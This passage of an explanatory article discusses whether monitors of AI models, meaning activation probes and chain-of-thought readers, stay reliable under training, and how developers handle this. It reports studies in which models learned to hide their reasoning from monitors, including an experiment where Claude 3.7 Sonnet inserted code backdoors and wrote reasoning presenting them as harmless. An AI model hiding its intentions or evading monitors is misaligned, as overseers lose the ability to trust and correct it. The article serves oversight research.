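The evidence is mixed on whether keeping a monitor out of training keeps it reliable. In Wong and colleagues' coding experiment, language-model judges that were not used in training also became less accurate, but scores from probes at some distant layers held up. Goodfire itself notes that tools that share an assumption, such as superposition, may also share blind spots.

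Developers can also train a new probe after the penalised training, as Wehner and Fritz did for toxicity. This requires labelled examples of the new model's misbehaviour, which are hard to collect if the misbehaviour is well hidden. Nanda expects a new probe to work in many cases if the penalised probe stayed fixed during training. He is more worried about retraining the penalised probe every hundred steps or so, because this could remove every form of the concept that a probe can read.

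A held-out monitor can lose accuracy even if developers never train against it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports this for monitors that read a model's reasoning, in models trained only to produce safe-looking outputs. The model may generalise from writing safe-looking answers to writing safe-looking reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. Mitrani, sassanb and colleagues found in *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks* that a model that learns to hide its reasoning from a monitor can also hide it on new tasks. Similar effects could occur in activations, since the same weights produce the activations and the text.

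Using several detectors in training may make evasion harder, but it leaves fewer for the final test. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to hide backdoors in code from monitors. Against a monitor that read only the output, the model used its reasoning to design subtler backdoors. Against one that also read the reasoning, it wrote reasoning that presented the backdoor as harmless. With both monitors in place, reasoning no longer helped the model succeed without setting off the one that read the reasoning.

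### What developers have said and done

The clearest public commitments concern chains of thought rather than activations. According to Nanda, the current convention is to accept training on behaviour, reject training on the chain of thought, and ignore internals. OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* says that the company avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice".

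Goodfire comes closest to a stated policy on model internals. It considers its proposals for combining training and testing to be hypothetical, and wants them tested extensively before anyone uses them to train a leading model.

The reasons for protecting chains of thought apply to activation monitors too. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that reading the chain of thought won't catch harms that need no complex reasoning, and that advanced models may learn to hide their intentions in it. Monitoring a feature might help catch these cases, but only if the feature still works after training.

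Companies have found even the existing rule hard to follow. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the chain of thought during some of the training for released models. It corrected the affected rewards and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with that analysis.

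Anthropic made similar mistakes more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time, as well as an earlier, smaller error in Opus 4.6. Unclear priorities seem to have caused the mistake with Claude Opus 4. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't consider them a significant safety risk for that model, but wrote that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable ones.

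A company that wanted to reserve a feature for testing could make the same mistakes. To avoid them, it would have to keep the feature's scores out of reward calculations, data filters and the choice of training tasks. It would also have to record any accidental exposure so that later testers knew how far to trust the feature.
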